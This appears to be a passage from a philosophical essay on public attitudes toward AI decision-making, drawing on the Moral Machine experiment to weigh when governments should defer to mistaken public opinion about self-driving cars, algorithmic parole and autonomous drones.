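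Awad and colleagues found a similar pattern with a third method. After making their choices, 585,531 Moral Machine users adjusted sliders to show how much each feature should matter, with the midpoint meaning that it shouldn't matter. The most common position was the midpoint for gender but not for age. The only clear reversal was on social status, where users had favoured high-status people in their choices but then put the slider in the middle. Each slider started at an estimate based on the user's earlier choices, which probably kept some answers close to those choices. This makes the move towards equality on status more convincing.

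An intuition that holds across several formats is a better starting point for reflective equilibrium than one found in only one. Few handover scenarios have been tested this way. Hinton's question, for example, did not offer the option of a human surgeon advised by AI, and the Nigerian drone study did not offer the option of calling off the attack.

### When the public is mistaken

Public opinion can matter to a government even when it is badly founded, because a safe self-driving car saves nobody if people refuse to use it. *The Moral Machine experiment* argues that society needs to agree on principles for these cars before they face such accidents, and Awad and colleagues warn that deaths which offend the public could derail the industry.

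Suppose that human drivers kill 10,000 people a year. If everyone switched to self-driving cars, the safest possible program would reduce this to 5,000, and a slightly less safe but more popular program would reduce it to 5,200. If only 30% of driving switches to the safest program because people dislike it, 8,500 people will die each year. If 80% switches to the popular one, 6,160 will die. A government that cares only about saving lives should choose the popular program, even if the public's reasons for liking it are confused.

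Another reason is democratic and doesn't depend on how many people buy the cars. Citizens are entitled to a say in the rules they live under, even when they are mistaken. Suppose a minister hands parole decisions to a machine against the wishes of most voters, because psychologists have debunked their objections. That minister claims the kind of authority over other citizens that Estlund criticises in rule by experts. The minister may try to change the voters' minds but should be slow to overrule them.

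This gives the government a reason to respect public opinion but doesn't make that opinion true. That reason also has limits. If most people sincerely wanted self-driving cars to save the rich before the poor, the poor would still have a right to equal protection. Germany's ethics code for automated driving already rejects choosing victims by their personal features. When a treatment affects only the patient who chooses it, other people's discomfort is a weak reason to forbid it.

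The democratic argument is weakest in war. American voters can decide whether their army buys autonomous drones, but people in a Nigerian village, who cannot vote in the United States, would be harmed if the voters were wrong. Sparrow insists that the Martens Clause refers to a global public, which would at least include the villagers.
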